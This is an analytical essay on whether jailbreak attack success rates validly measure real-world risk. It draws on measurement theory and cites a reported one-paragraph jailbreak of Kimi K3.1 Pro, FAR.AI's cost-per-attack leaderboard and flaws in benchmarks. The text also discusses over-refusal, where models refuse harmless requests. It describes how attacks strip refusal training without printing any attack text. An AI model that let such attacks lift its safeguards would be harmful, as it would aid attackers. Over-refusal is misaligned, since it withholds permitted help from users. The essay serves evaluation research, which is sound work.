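# Construct Validity of Jailbreak Success Rates as Measures of Real-World Risk

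## Jailbreaks and how their success is counted

A jailbreak is an input crafted to make an AI model give help that its safeguards are meant to withhold. These safeguards are training the model to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring and banning accounts. Researchers usually report a jailbreak's effectiveness as an attack success rate (ASR), the fraction of harmful requests for which a judge labels the attack a success. The judge may be a person, a fixed rule or another model. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) observe in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that researchers routinely use such rates to claim that one system is more vulnerable than another, or that a new protection has made a system safer. It is then easy to interpret a high rate as a high risk of real harm.

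A November 2026 test of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI had introduced in October, produced a pair of rates about as stark as the method allows. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as the company's most capable open-weight model of its size, meaning that anyone may download its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and run it on their own machines. Moonshot reports a score of 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, compared with 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

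The testers work with FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety. As Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) report in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, they asked the model for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, both directly and under a jailbreak. When they asked directly, the model gave a compliant answer 0.3% of the time. Under the jailbreak it gave harmful help on up to 99.4% of requests. The jailbreak was one short piece of text, the same for every request, and it worked in every threat domain they tried. (The "up to" marks a maximum, so the average may be lower.)

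Only the model's readiness to answer changed between the two measurements, not what it had learned. A few lines of text can change that readiness because of how a chat model learns to refuse.

### Where refusals come from

A chat model starts out as a network trained on an enormous body of writing to predict the next piece of a text. At this stage it has no particular tendency to refuse, and it will continue a set of instructions whatever they are for. Developers then train it further, in a stage called post-training, on example conversations that include some refusals of harmful requests. They also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare alternative replies, a second model is trained to predict which ones people prefer, and the chat model is trained to produce replies that the second model scores highly. *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents* (Mao, Cui and colleagues,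 2025), a survey of jailbreak research, names reinforcement learning from human feedback and safety filtering as the usual remedies for inappropriate output.

What comes out of post-training is a tendency. The model still assigns some probability to every possible reply, and for requests that resemble the harmful ones in its training, most of that probability now sits on a refusal. The knowledge that would go into a harmful answer mostly remains in the weights. An attacker therefore has no need to teach the model anything. It is enough to find a form of input for which the learned refusal is no longer the likely reply. Mao and colleagues write this as an optimisation problem:

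x* = argmax P(M(x) = y)

Here M is the model, y is the output the attacker wants, and x* is the input x that makes y most probable. The formula does not require y to be true or useful.

Refusal training is often only one of several safeguards. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) lists two others: filters on inputs and outputs, and monitors that read a model's reasoning before it answers. In the technical report behind that announcement, *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) urge developers to combine such layers so that one catches what another misses. A company that hosts its own model can also watch for suspicious accounts and close them. Once the weights are public, the company can't enforce most of these safeguards on downloaded copies. The weights of Moonshot AI's 2.8-trillion-parameter *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, for example, are on Hugging Face,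 and whoever downloads them decides whether to run any filters, so the model's own training may be the only safeguard left.

Mao and colleagues distinguish attacks that tamper with a model during training from attacks that use crafted inputs once it is in use. Here, "jailbreak" means the second kind. Timm and colleagues collected 67 building blocks for such inputs, most of them adapted from published papers, public code and online forums, and calculated that these combine into more than a hundred million distinct attacks. Few of them require much mathematics. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI said in an interview for Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that, as a machine learning researcher, he was surprised that many of the most effective techniques "aren't technical at all".

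### From replies to a rate

Suppose a tester writes 50 harmful requests, applies a jailbreak to each, and sends the results to a model. A judge reads the 50 replies and labels 20 of them successful. The attack success rate is 20/50, or 40%. (With so few requests, chance alone leaves a 95% confidence interval of roughly 28% to 54% around that figure.) In the notation of Chouldechova and colleagues, lightly simplified:

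ASR = (1/n) Σ J(L(τ(Pᵢ)); Pᵢ)

Each Pᵢ is a base request, the harmful request in plain wording before any attack, and n is the number of base requests. The attack τ turns the base request into a new prompt, and the target model L replies to that prompt. The judge J compares the reply with the base request and returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If the tester sends the base requests without τ, the same formula gives a baseline rate, such as the 0.3% for Kimi K3.1 Pro. A baseline that low means that the model recognised and refused nearly all of these requests, so the attack accounts for almost everything above it.

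A model's behaviour depends on its system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation), its temperature (how much randomness goes into the choice of each word) and the maximum length of its replies, none of which the symbol L specifies. Two testers who name the same model but choose different settings are, in effect, testing different targets.

The success rate also depends on how repeated attempts are counted. Because most models answer with some randomness, a tester may send each attacked request several times and must then decide how to combine the results, a step known as aggregation. Suppose the same 50 requests are each tried ten times, and 25 of the 500 replies are successes, spread over 20 of the requests. The rate is 5% if counted by reply, but 40% if counted by request, with one success in ten being enough. Chouldechova and colleagues call the name "attack success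 rate" misleading for this reason, since it usually reflects the share of the attacker's goals that were met rather than the share of attacks that worked.

Mao and colleagues sort the literature's methods of judging replies into human evaluation, keyword searches, evaluation by a language model, a ready-made scoring service called Perspective API, and custom methods. Any of them can mislabel a reply, and the success rate then includes that error.

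A jailbreak success rate depends on six things: the base requests, the attack, the target model and its settings, the number of attempts, the judge, and the aggregation method. Changing any one of them can change the rate, even if the model's weights stay the same.

Some testers report more than a single percentage. For FAR.AI's July 2026 leaderboard, Timm and colleagues computed each attack's success rate in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. They called an attack universal if its rate exceeded 75% in at least one domain, then counted the universal attacks and estimated the cost of finding one. Among 1,000 randomly assembled attacks, 63 were universal against xAI's Grok 4.5 and 18 against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, so finding one would cost about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. They found none against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's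 GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimates that an attacker using the same method would probably have to spend more than $14,000 to find one, if one exists.

A price is easier to picture than a percentage, but it depends on every choice behind the rates used to calculate it. Under the 75% threshold, an attack with a rate of 76% in a single domain counts, but one with a rate of 74% in all five does not. The choice of attacks matters at least as much. When experts combined the building blocks instead of leaving it to random search, 385 of 500 attacks were universal against Grok 4.5 and 231 against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Timm and colleagues also left out methods that adjust an attack based on the target's answers, so a persistent attacker might well do better than any of these figures.

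MLCommons' *jailbreak v0.5 whitepaper*, which describes an industry benchmark, defines a "resilience gap" as the share of acceptable replies without an attack minus the share under attack, with the same evaluators judging both. The same subtraction on FAR.AI's figures for Kimi K3.1 Pro gives a gap of up to 99.1 percentage points, from 99.7% to 0.6%. The gap isolates what the attack changed, but it does not measure how much harm an unacceptable reply could do.

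### How the metric became standard

The success rate took on its present role in 2023 and 2024. In 2023 Zou and colleagues released AdvBench, a set of about 500 harmful instructions, along with an automated attack. They counted an attack as successful if the reply contained no phrase from a list of stock refusals. The set was free and the scoring took seconds, and many later papers used both. Three benchmarks followed in 2024. HarmBench, by Mazeika and colleagues, paired 510 harmful behaviours with a classifier trained to judge replies, and compared 18 attack methods across 33 models and defences. JailbreakBench, by Chao and colleagues, combined 100 behaviours with a leaderboard and a public archive of attack prompts, so that others could reproduce a reported rate. Souly and colleagues found that existing judges overstated how well many jailbreaks worked, and built StrongREJECT with a judge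 that also rates how specific and convincing a reply is.

### What counts as harmful help

By 2026 the refusal-phrase method had a further problem, because OpenAI now trains models to give what it calls safe completions, which engage with a request but leave out the dangerous part. Someone who asks such a model how to build explosives may get a list of licensed pyrotechnicians and a safety lecture. A judge that looks only at how the reply opens would record a successful attack. According to Cognitive Revolution, FAR.AI instead checks whether each response genuinely complies, whether it is relevant to what the attacker wanted, and how many points it covers on a rubric written for that goal. Struppek and Pelrine, two of the three people behind the Kimi test, also worked on the leaderboard that uses these checks. The Kimi test, too, counted harmful help, which is a stricter standard than the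 absence of a refusal phrase.

Still, a reply can cover the points of a rubric without containing instructions that work, and a working answer may add little to what the person could have found elsewhere. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company said it had reduced the model's capabilities for offensive hacking. Unlike refusal, this protection limits how much the model can help even when it complies. If it worked, the model could comply with every cyber request under attack and still help a hacker less than a more capable model that complies with half of them, but its higher attack success rate would wrongly rank it as the more dangerous of the two.

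The day after FAR.AI published its test, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reported a proposal from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, to grade jailbreaks by the capability they give an attacker, their scope and how easy they are to deploy. The proposal is modeled on CVSS, the scale security teams use to rate the severity of software flaws. FAR.AI's result is strong evidence on scope, since the attack worked across chemical, biological and cyber requests, and on ease, since it took a few lines of text that never had to change. But the rates provide almost no evidence about capability gained. Kimi K3.1 Pro went from refusing almost everything to refusing, at the extreme, almost nothing, but that change shows little about how much its answers would help an attacker.

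## What validity theory asks of a success rate

The gap between what a test records and what its users want to know is an old problem in psychology. Nobody can observe a person's intelligence or anxiety directly, so a tester who reports a score for either must argue that the score reflects it. Psychologists call such a property a construct. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support reading a score as a measure of its construct. Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) extended the idea beyond people to scores for groups, situations and objects. For a jailbreak success rate, the constructs that matter most are real-world risk and robustness, meaning how well a model's safeguards withstand attack.

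### The network around a score

Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association worked out what publishers should investigate before releasing a test. Its main innovation was the term construct validity, which two of its members explained in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955). An employer who only wants to predict job performance can correlate test scores with that outcome, which psychologists call a criterion. A teacher testing spelling can show that the test words fairly sample the words pupils should know. Construct validation is for qualities that no criterion or set of test items fully defines.

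Jailbreak success rates can't easily be validated against a direct measure of real-world risk. The obvious measure would be a count of the attacks that people carried out with a model's help, but investigators may never learn that a model played a part, and a model can be dangerous before anyone has misused it.

Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. That correlation alone supports only a prediction about sweating. Calling the test a measure of proneness to anxiety requires other results. The scores also correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. The test scores have almost no correlation with social class or career aims, which makes it hard to argue that the test measures academic ambition. Cronbach and Meehl call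 the system of laws that ties a construct to other constructs and to observations a nomological network.

A network for jailbreak success rates would need similar predictions. If a low rate reflects robustness, other testers using other attacks should also find the model hard to break. The rate should fall further when the developer adds a working safeguard, and it should hardly change when a second competent judge scores the same replies. If a high rate reflects real-world risk, people with bad intentions should accomplish more with a high-rate model than with a low-rate one. The predictions about robustness could all hold even if the one about risk failed.

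A failed prediction doesn't show where the fault lies. Cronbach and Meehl point out that when two tests of the same construct disagree, either test may be bad or the theory connecting them may be wrong. But a tester whose results keep coming out negative must eventually give up the claim of validity. They also require the users of a test to share roughly the same network. If one researcher takes "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility, they can draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence about whether a test works. "Safety" is ambiguous in a similar way in jailbreak research. Some readers take it to mean refusing harmful requests, and others take it to mean not helping anyone do harm. A model that readily gives out useless instructions is unsafe by the first definition but fairly safe by the second.

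Cronbach and Meehl wanted testers to estimate how valid an interpretation of test scores is, not just declare it valid. Suppose creativity is defined as unrelated to knowledge, but scores on a creativity test correlate 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge. The square of a correlation is the share of variance that two measures have in common, so at least 0.40² = 16% of the reliable variation in scores is irrelevant to creativity. If the scores also correlate 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires creativity, then 0.60² = 36% is a tentative lower bound on the relevant share, which puts that share between 36% and 84%. To do the same for jailbreaks, researchers would need success rates for many models, along with independent measures of each model's general ability and of how much help it gives.

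### What a score leaves out and what it lets in

Messick, who set out his scheme in a 1989 chapter, describes two threats to validity that he considers present in every assessment. One is construct underrepresentation, which means that the test is too narrow and misses part of the construct. A jailbreak test that uses only single messages underrepresents robustness if attackers also use long conversations. FAR.AI's leaderboard also underrepresents it if real attackers use the adaptive methods the leaderboard left out.

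The other threat is construct-irrelevant variance, in which something other than the construct affects the scores and makes a test too hard or too easy. Poor readers score too low on a history exam written in difficult prose, and people who already know a famous passage score too high on a reading test that uses it. Jailbreak tests have similar problems. Some attacks disguise a request so heavily that a weak model cannot decode it and replies with nonsense, so the attack fails even though no safeguard stopped it. A model trained on a public set of harmful requests may refuse those requests but still answer similar ones.

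Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on adversarial testing, adds over-refusal to the list. A model that refuses to discuss any sensitive topic will have a very low success rate, but part of its apparent robustness is only a general tendency to refuse. Evaluators can address this by including harmless requests and counting how many the model refuses, much as a medical test must also be tried on healthy people.

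What counts as irrelevant depends on the construct. In Messick's example, skill in communicating mathematical ideas could contaminate a test of mathematical knowledge but belongs in a test of a broader "mathematical power". Similarly, a model's general ability is a contaminant if the success rate is supposed to measure how well safeguards hold, but it is a large part of the construct if the rate is supposed to measure danger. A rate that ignores ability can therefore be a decent measure of robustness but is too narrow to be a good measure of risk.

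Messick also counts the social consequences of testing as evidence about validity, but a bad consequence counts against an interpretation of the scores only if it comes from one of the two threats to validity. Suppose a hospital rejects a model because of its high jailbreak rate. If the rate was high because the test included harmless medical questions, the hospital's loss is evidence of poor validity. If the model really did give out dangerous instructions, the measurement was sound, and whether to accept the loss is a policy question.

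### An argument from score to use

Kane, another measurement researcher, gave testers a way to organise this evidence. The tester first writes down every inference and assumption that leads from the observed performances to the conclusion or decision. Then the tester, or a critic, checks whether any steps are missing and whether each step is plausible. Kane's 2013 version has four kinds of steps: scoring a performance, generalising from the tested tasks to others like them, extrapolating from test conditions to conditions outside the test, and making a decision.

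In 1992 Kane applied the method to a placement test that sends students to either remedial algebra or calculus, and identified seven assumptions behind it. Messick found the approach helpful but noticed a missing assumption. The test added up points across all the algebra skills, so strength in one skill could offset a serious weakness in another, and Kane had not asked whether it was sensible to place students that way. An average success rate also lets results in one domain offset results in another. A model that refuses every request about fraud and answers every request about pathogens could get the same average as one that does the reverse. FAR.AI's 75% threshold at least prevents this, because it applies to each domain separately.

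The American Educational Research Association and two other bodies publish the testing profession's shared rulebook, the *Standards for Educational & Psychological Testing* (2014). Under the *Standards*, validity belongs to a particular interpretation of scores for a particular use, so calling a test valid makes no sense without saying what it is valid for. The *Standards* describes five sources of evidence: the content of the test, the processes behind the responses, the internal structure of the scores, their relations to other variables, and the consequences of testing. Evidence about processes also covers how responses are scored. An examiner should mark an essay on its argument rather than its handwriting, and an automated jailbreak judge should score a reply on the help it gives rather than its length or tone.

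The *Standards* also require a test's developer to supply evidence for the uses the developer intends, and anyone who uses the scores for another purpose to supply evidence for that use. If researchers publish a benchmark to compare refusal training and a government agency reads the results as a ranking of how dangerous models are, the agency has to supply the evidence for that interpretation.

Researchers disagree about whether "validity" should cover both what a score means and whether people should use it for some purpose. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, argues that the word has come to refer to these two incompatible concerns. Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, defends keeping interpretation and use together. For jailbreak rates, the dispute is mostly about labels. Whether a 40% rate reflects weak safeguards is a different question from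 whether a company should delay a release because of it, but anyone deciding on a delay needs to answer both.

### Does the attribute have to exist?

In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) propose that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. On this view, correlations and good arguments may help a researcher find out whether a test is valid, but they do not make it valid.

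Applying the standard to robustness requires an experiment, which is easier to run on models than on people. A developer can strengthen or weaken a model's refusal training, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether the success rate changes accordingly. The Kimi test cannot replace this experiment because the testers changed the input rather than the model.

It is less clear that robustness is a single attribute. The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter shows what assuming so would mean, using a formula from the statistics of exams:

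Pr(resist) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's robustness, b is the strength of the attack, and a is how sharply that attack separates robust models from weak ones. When θ equals b, the model resists half the time. As long as a is positive, a model with a higher θ is more likely to resist any given attack. So if one model reliably does better against disguised requests and another against long conversations, a single θ for each model can't describe both results. An overall success rate would then average different weaknesses, and the ranking of the two models would depend on the mix of attacks the tester chose.

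Much of real-world risk lies outside the model. A new vaccine, for example, could lower the risk from a model's biological advice without changing the advice or the success rate. By the standard of Borsboom and colleagues, the rate therefore cannot measure that risk. It might still help predict it, as a barometer measures air pressure and helps predict storms. But forecasters can rely on barometers because long records link pressure readings to the weather that followed, and a success rate needs a comparable link to harm.

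### From a vague concept to a number

In 2001, the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier described how researchers turn a loose idea into a score. Researchers start with a background concept, the whole range of things people mean by a word such as "democracy". They choose one meaning and define it explicitly, build an instrument to detect it, and apply the instrument to cases. Wallach and colleagues applied this scheme to evaluating generative AI in 2025, and Chouldechova and colleagues applied it to jailbreaks.

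Errors can enter at each step, and a better instrument does not fix a bad definition. Chouldechova and colleagues give the deliberately silly example of defining undesirable behaviour as any reply that contains the word "hibiscus". A judge could apply that definition perfectly without measuring safety. In a more realistic case, developers test a British search engine for toxic speech using an American definition. Chouldechova and colleagues observe that most jailbreak studies use refusal as their working definition of safety.

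The problem is common across AI testing. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. They found recurring weaknesses in how researchers defined what they were measuring, chose tasks and scored results, which undermined the claims the benchmarks were meant to support.

Chouldechova and colleagues ask researchers to begin with a threat model, a statement of who the attacker is, what the attacker wants, and what access, skill and effort are available. They write it as M = (s, D, C). The criterion s states exactly which replies count as a success for a given request. D is the distribution of harmful requests that the researcher cares about, and C covers the conditions, such as whether the attacker can see the model's weights. Together these define the estimand, the exact quantity that a success rate is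 supposed to estimate. For one attack τ, one target model L and one reply per request, it is

α = Pr[s(L(τ(P)); P) = 1], with P drawn from D.

The formula for the success rate is similar, but it uses a finite list of requests in place of D and a judge J in place of s. The researcher wants to know about s but can only observe J.

Comparing two rates requires two conditions. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the estimands are worth comparing. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a hypothetical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% on the old one. If the 65% were actually two-year survival, no doctor would accept the comparison, however many patients took part. Jailbreak researchers make the same mistake when they compare a rate based on one reply per request with a rate that counts any success among hundreds of replies. Comparing topics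 is risky for a similar reason, since a higher rate for adult content than for hate speech may only mean that the adult content requests were milder. The comparison would make sense if both sets of requests came from what people actually ask a deployed system, because the rates would then describe how often the system misbehaves on each topic in ordinary use.

Measurement validity, the other condition, means that the rates accurately estimate those estimands. It fails if the listed requests are not harmful, or if the judge makes more mistakes on one model's replies than on another's. Using the same procedure for every model does not guarantee measurement validity. If a developer trains a new version of a model on the benchmark's requests, the same test no longer measures the same thing. A fair comparison may also need different procedures. For example, a test of toxic speech in Canada needs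 one definition but different materials in English and French.

An earlier version of this work, *AI Red Teaming Through the Lens of Measurement Theory* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), concluded that success rates generally should not be compared across time, settings or systems. The later paper sets out when they can be compared, which is more useful to someone choosing between two models.

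The framework is also limited because its criterion, s, applies only to a request and a reply. A researcher could define s strictly enough to require that the reply be correct, but not that it add to what a particular person could already do, or that the person go on to act. A success rate can therefore satisfy both of Chouldechova and colleagues' conditions and still measure what a model says under attack rather than harm.

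### Four claims people make from a success rate

The most modest claim is that a weakness exists. One real success is enough to establish it, and the percentage hardly matters.

Many practitioners would say that they red team, or attack a system to find its flaws, only to find examples. They would say this doesn't require measurement theory, because one success is enough to show that an attack can work. In 2024, Anthropic described red teaming as a qualitative approach that can come before quantitative evaluation. Chouldechova and colleagues largely agree. They reply that not all red teaming can or should produce measurements, and their argument is mainly about rates that someone might compare.

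The reply is fair. The objection applies to the example, but not to the percentage printed beside it or to a table that ranks models by that percentage. Even a single example needs a standard for success, because without one a careless judge could report that a safeguard failed when it held. A failed search proves little without a theory of sampling. If a tester draws 1,000 attacks at random from some pool and none succeeds, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of the attacks in that pool would work. That figure doesn't cover attacks outside the pool, which a determined attacker may well try.

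A stronger claim is that one system is safer than another, or that one attack beats another. Chouldechova and colleagues built their framework for such comparisons. A valid comparison needs matching estimands, a judge whose errors don't favour either side, and enough requests to rule out chance.

Anyone who claims that a developer's safeguards have improved is comparing success rates over time and attributing the change to the safeguards. Cronbach and Meehl credit the psychologist Harold Gulliksen with a distinction about coaching that applies here: a test is still a good measure of pupils' ability if coaching improves their schoolwork along with their scores, but a poor one if only the scores rise. A developer who blocks the published attacks has similarly coached the model. Convincing evidence of improvement would be a lower success rate on requests and attacks that the developer had never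 seen, with no rise in refusals of harmless requests. The judge also needs to be rechecked, because a new version of the model may refuse in a different style, which a judge tuned to the old style may mislabel.

The strongest claim is that the model is dangerous in the world. None of the evidence for the other three is enough for it.

### The steps from a success rate to danger

Kane's method is to write out the steps and test each one. For a claim of danger there are at least six.

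| Step | What has to be true | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | The test requests resemble what the attackers in question would ask for | Specialists match the requests to a stated threat model | Many requests are harmless, trivial or near-copies of each other |
| Attempts | The tester's number of tries is realistic for those attackers | Results for each request, over the number of tries an attacker could make | Success takes hundreds of tries, and the company closes accounts after a few |
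| Judging | The judge's labels agree with the definition of success | Experts who don't know the judge's labels agree with them, for each model and attack | The judge often mistakes lectures or nonsense for help |
| Correctness | The answers would work | Experts, or safe substitute tasks, confirm the essential steps | Answers leave out or garble a step that the task depends on |
| Uplift | People achieve more with the model than with their other resources | A controlled trial in which the group with the model does better | A large trial finds no meaningful difference between the groups |
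| Misuse | Someone would use that help and get as far as causing harm | Investigations that trace real incidents to a model's help | Attackers prefer other tools, or later obstacles reliably stop them |

In Kane's terms, the judging step is scoring, the steps about requests and attempts are generalisation, and the last three are extrapolation. Deciding what to do about the danger would be a further step, with its own benefits and harms.

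The *Standards* state that, for tests in general, strong evidence for one step does not make up for weak evidence at another. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule to filters that score prompts, where evidence that a score detects harmful intent is not evidence that it predicts which attacks will succeed. In the Kimi test, the number of attempts is a minor worry because anyone who downloads the weights can try as often as they like, and judging is less of a worry because the testers counted only harmful help. Neither fact bears on whether a chemist would find the answers correct. Without evidence on that point, the step remains an open question and has not been shown to fail.

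A weak step can also lead to underestimating risk. A low success rate from one try per request may be a poor guide to how often an attacker who keeps trying will succeed. Even a true rate of 2% may be dangerous if that 2% includes the one answer an attacker could not have found anywhere else.

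## Which harmful requests are tested

No tester can try every harmful request, so every success rate comes from a sample. A rate of 40% on 100 requests applies to a larger domain only if those requests represent it. Psychologists call this content validity, which means that the items on a test belong to the domain it is about and cover that domain in sensible proportions. For jailbreak tests, that domain is the D in the threat model of Chouldechova and colleagues. There is no complete list of harmful requests to sample from at random, so researchers write their own or borrow someone else's.

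### How the common sets came about

Many test sets start from a list of forbidden topics. Chu and colleagues, who compared 17 jailbreak methods, took 16 categories from the usage policies of Google, OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft and developed ten requests for each. The WildGuard team chose topics by hand, had GPT-4 write the requests, and kept those that a majority of three annotators found harmful, according to *aiXamine* (2025). They spread the requests evenly over 13 kinds of harm, which in *WildGuard* (2024) include both copyright violations and cyberattacks. HarmBench also has a separate category for copyright, according to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026). Dividing requests equally among categories doesn't reflect how often people make each kind of request or how much damage an answer could do.

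New test sets often draw on older ones. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) traces a large set called AIR-Bench 2024 back to HarmBench and SALAD-Bench. HarmBench drew on AdvBench, and SALAD-Bench merged eight earlier sets, including AdvBench. When results on two such sets agree, part of the reason may be that they contain the same requests.

Some researchers also filter requests by whether they work. In *MultiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to write attacks that run over several messages, and kept the ones that succeeded. During this process, the share of requests for high-risk medical, legal or financial advice rose from 8% to 25%, while the share about fraud and market deception fell from 20% to 9%. Song and colleagues present their set's high success rates as a merit, and they do make the set useful for finding weaknesses. But the set can't show how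 often attacks work in general, because it is made of attacks that already worked on some models.

### Requests that break no rule

Chu and colleagues also sent their 160 requests to each model with no attack. Success rates ranged from 0.31 for Llama 2 7B Chat to 0.52 for Vicuna 7B, and reached 0.8 to 0.94 in some categories, such as adult content. Either these models were very unsafe or many of the requests were not harmful.

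Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that some under adult content were questions about how to use adult dating apps and how the subscriptions of adult websites work, which the companies' policies do not forbid on any reasonable reading. In the political category, Chu and colleagues had reported success rates above 0.80 on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 despite OpenAI's explicit ban. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break the policy for 1 of the 10 requests in that category, while 7 were borderline and 2 were clearly not violations.

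Many of the ten requests ask whether a model *can* do something, such as produce campaign emails, and don't name a candidate or an audience. In the sample answers that Chu and colleagues published, Llama 3 answered one of these requests with a phone script full of blanks and others by asking what the user wanted. It refused the only request that clearly broke the policy.

Harmless requests put a floor under the success rate. If a share m of the requests is harmless and a model answers those at a rate c, the expected result with a perfect record of what the model answered is

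expected rate = (1 − m)α + mc

where α is the true rate on the harmful ones. With m = 0.2 and c = 0.95, a model that refuses every harmful request still scores 19%. The seven borderline requests are harder to correct for, because the verdict depends on how one reads words such as "facilitate" in the policy. OpenAI has also revised that policy several times since, so a label that was right when the researchers wrote it may now be wrong.

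For some requests, the harm depends on who is asking. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) takes requests from SORRY-Bench and treats them as questions that only seem harmful, from users who go on to explain an innocent purpose. A test set with one label per request can't record this difference. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes an open-weight model, instead uses four levels: clearly harmless, grey but harmless, grey but harmful, and clearly harmful. Beam refuses or redirects 94.7% of clearly harmful requests but only 88.9% of all harmful ones, grey cases included. A tester could therefore raise Beam's measured failure rate from about 5% to more than 11% just by adding grey cases.

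### Near-copies

Many of AdvBench's 520 requests are near-copies of one another. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) scored how similar each request is to every other in the set. At a strict similarity threshold of 0.95, over 45% of the requests had a near-copy. At 0.85, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of school maths problems. Yet as recently as April, *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (2026) called AdvBench's requests "distinct" and relied on their diversity. HarmBench had much less duplication, with near-copies for 16% of its requests at 0.85, compared with 3.5% for the matching maths sample.

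Some of that similarity may come from phrasing, since two requests for a "step-by-step tutorial" look alike even if the tutorials differ. But Song and colleagues also found heavy repetition. They pooled ten published sets containing 7,047 requests, screened the requests for harmfulness and removed near-copies using a threshold of 0.7, which left 3,010. AdvBench shrank from 520 to 125, MaliciousInstruct from 100 to 38, SORRY-Bench from 450 to 234 and HarmBench from 200 to 155. Because the sets were pooled first, a request could also be removed for resembling one in another set, so AdvBench on its own probably contains more than 125 different requests.

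Repeated requests make a success rate look more precise than it is. If near-copies always succeed or fail together and AdvBench effectively contains 125 requests, the margin of error around a 50% rate is about 9 percentage points, compared with about 4 for 520 independent requests. Repetition also changes what the rate measures, because a theme with twenty versions counts twenty times. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, avoided this by using a 50-request subset that earlier researchers had picked to remove duplicates. That is the right fix, but with so few requests the margin grows to about 14 points.

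### What the sets leave out

*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) deliberately leaves out questions with details of child abuse, sexual abuse, animal abuse, torture and murder, to spare the researchers who would use the benchmark. Other requests go untested out of habit. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) notes that research concentrates on openly harmful tasks and rarely covers harmless tasks on harmful material, such as translating a dangerous document that the user already has.

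Who writes the requests also affects which harms are tested. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) warns that harms to LGBTQ+ people, young people and migrants may go unexamined if nobody writes requests that reflect them. The standard sets are in English and come from teams in a few jurisdictions. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) points out that a benchmark cannot show whether the harms it tests match those a system causes once people use it.

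Translating harmful requests does not show how models respond when the setting also changes. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) has 1,235 tasks that vary the language (English or Korean) separately from the setting (American or Korean). Models gave less help with harmful requests in Korean, but for many models a Korean setting partly offset this reduction. A tester who only translated American requests would have missed the effect of the setting and overestimated the models' safety in Korea.

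### Requests written by experts

FORTRESS, a set of requests from Knight and colleagues at the data company Scale AI, concentrates on severe harm. Of its 500 public requests, 180 concern chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, 132 concern political violence and terrorism, and 188 concern crime and fraud. Experienced red teamers wrote the requests, an independent expert reviewed each one, and the categories follow American and international law. Each request is paired with a harmless one on a similar topic, so a model can't do well overall by refusing the whole subject. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest risk score of 26 models, 14.09 out of 100, but refused 21.8% of the harmless requests. DeepSeek-R1 had a risk score of 78.05 and refused 0.6% of them.

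Unlike most sets, FORTRESS also considers whether an answer would give the user anything that a web search would not. Each request has four to seven yes-or-no scoring questions meant to identify help beyond what is easily accessible elsewhere. Companies define danger in a similar way. Amazon's threshold for weapons requires "material uplift" beyond public tools or research, according to *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025). An answer to the question about dating apps would obviously not provide such uplift.

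Still, FORTRESS relies on its writers' judgement of what is easy to find. Its scoring questions test whether a reply contains certain details, even if a search engine would have returned the same ones. Knight and colleagues acknowledge that their red teamers lack the specialist knowledge of real malicious actors. A more direct check would be to search online for each request first, grade the results with the same questions, and drop or mark the requests that a search already satisfies.

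Expert sets have gaps as well. FORTRESS leaves out offensive hacking because its authors found no objective threshold for risk there. Only 30 of its 500 public requests concern biological weapons, too few to support fine distinctions on that subject. *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models* (2025) adds 200 requests intended to fill gaps in the weapons domain, 50 each on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The requests assume a technically able attacker who is not an expert, and they are split equally among four kinds of help, from retrieving facts to guidance on synthesis. This set fits a stated threat model much more closely than a list of everything a usage policy forbids does. Across ten commercial models, attack success rates on these requests ranged from 2% to 96%.

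### Why equal weighting matters

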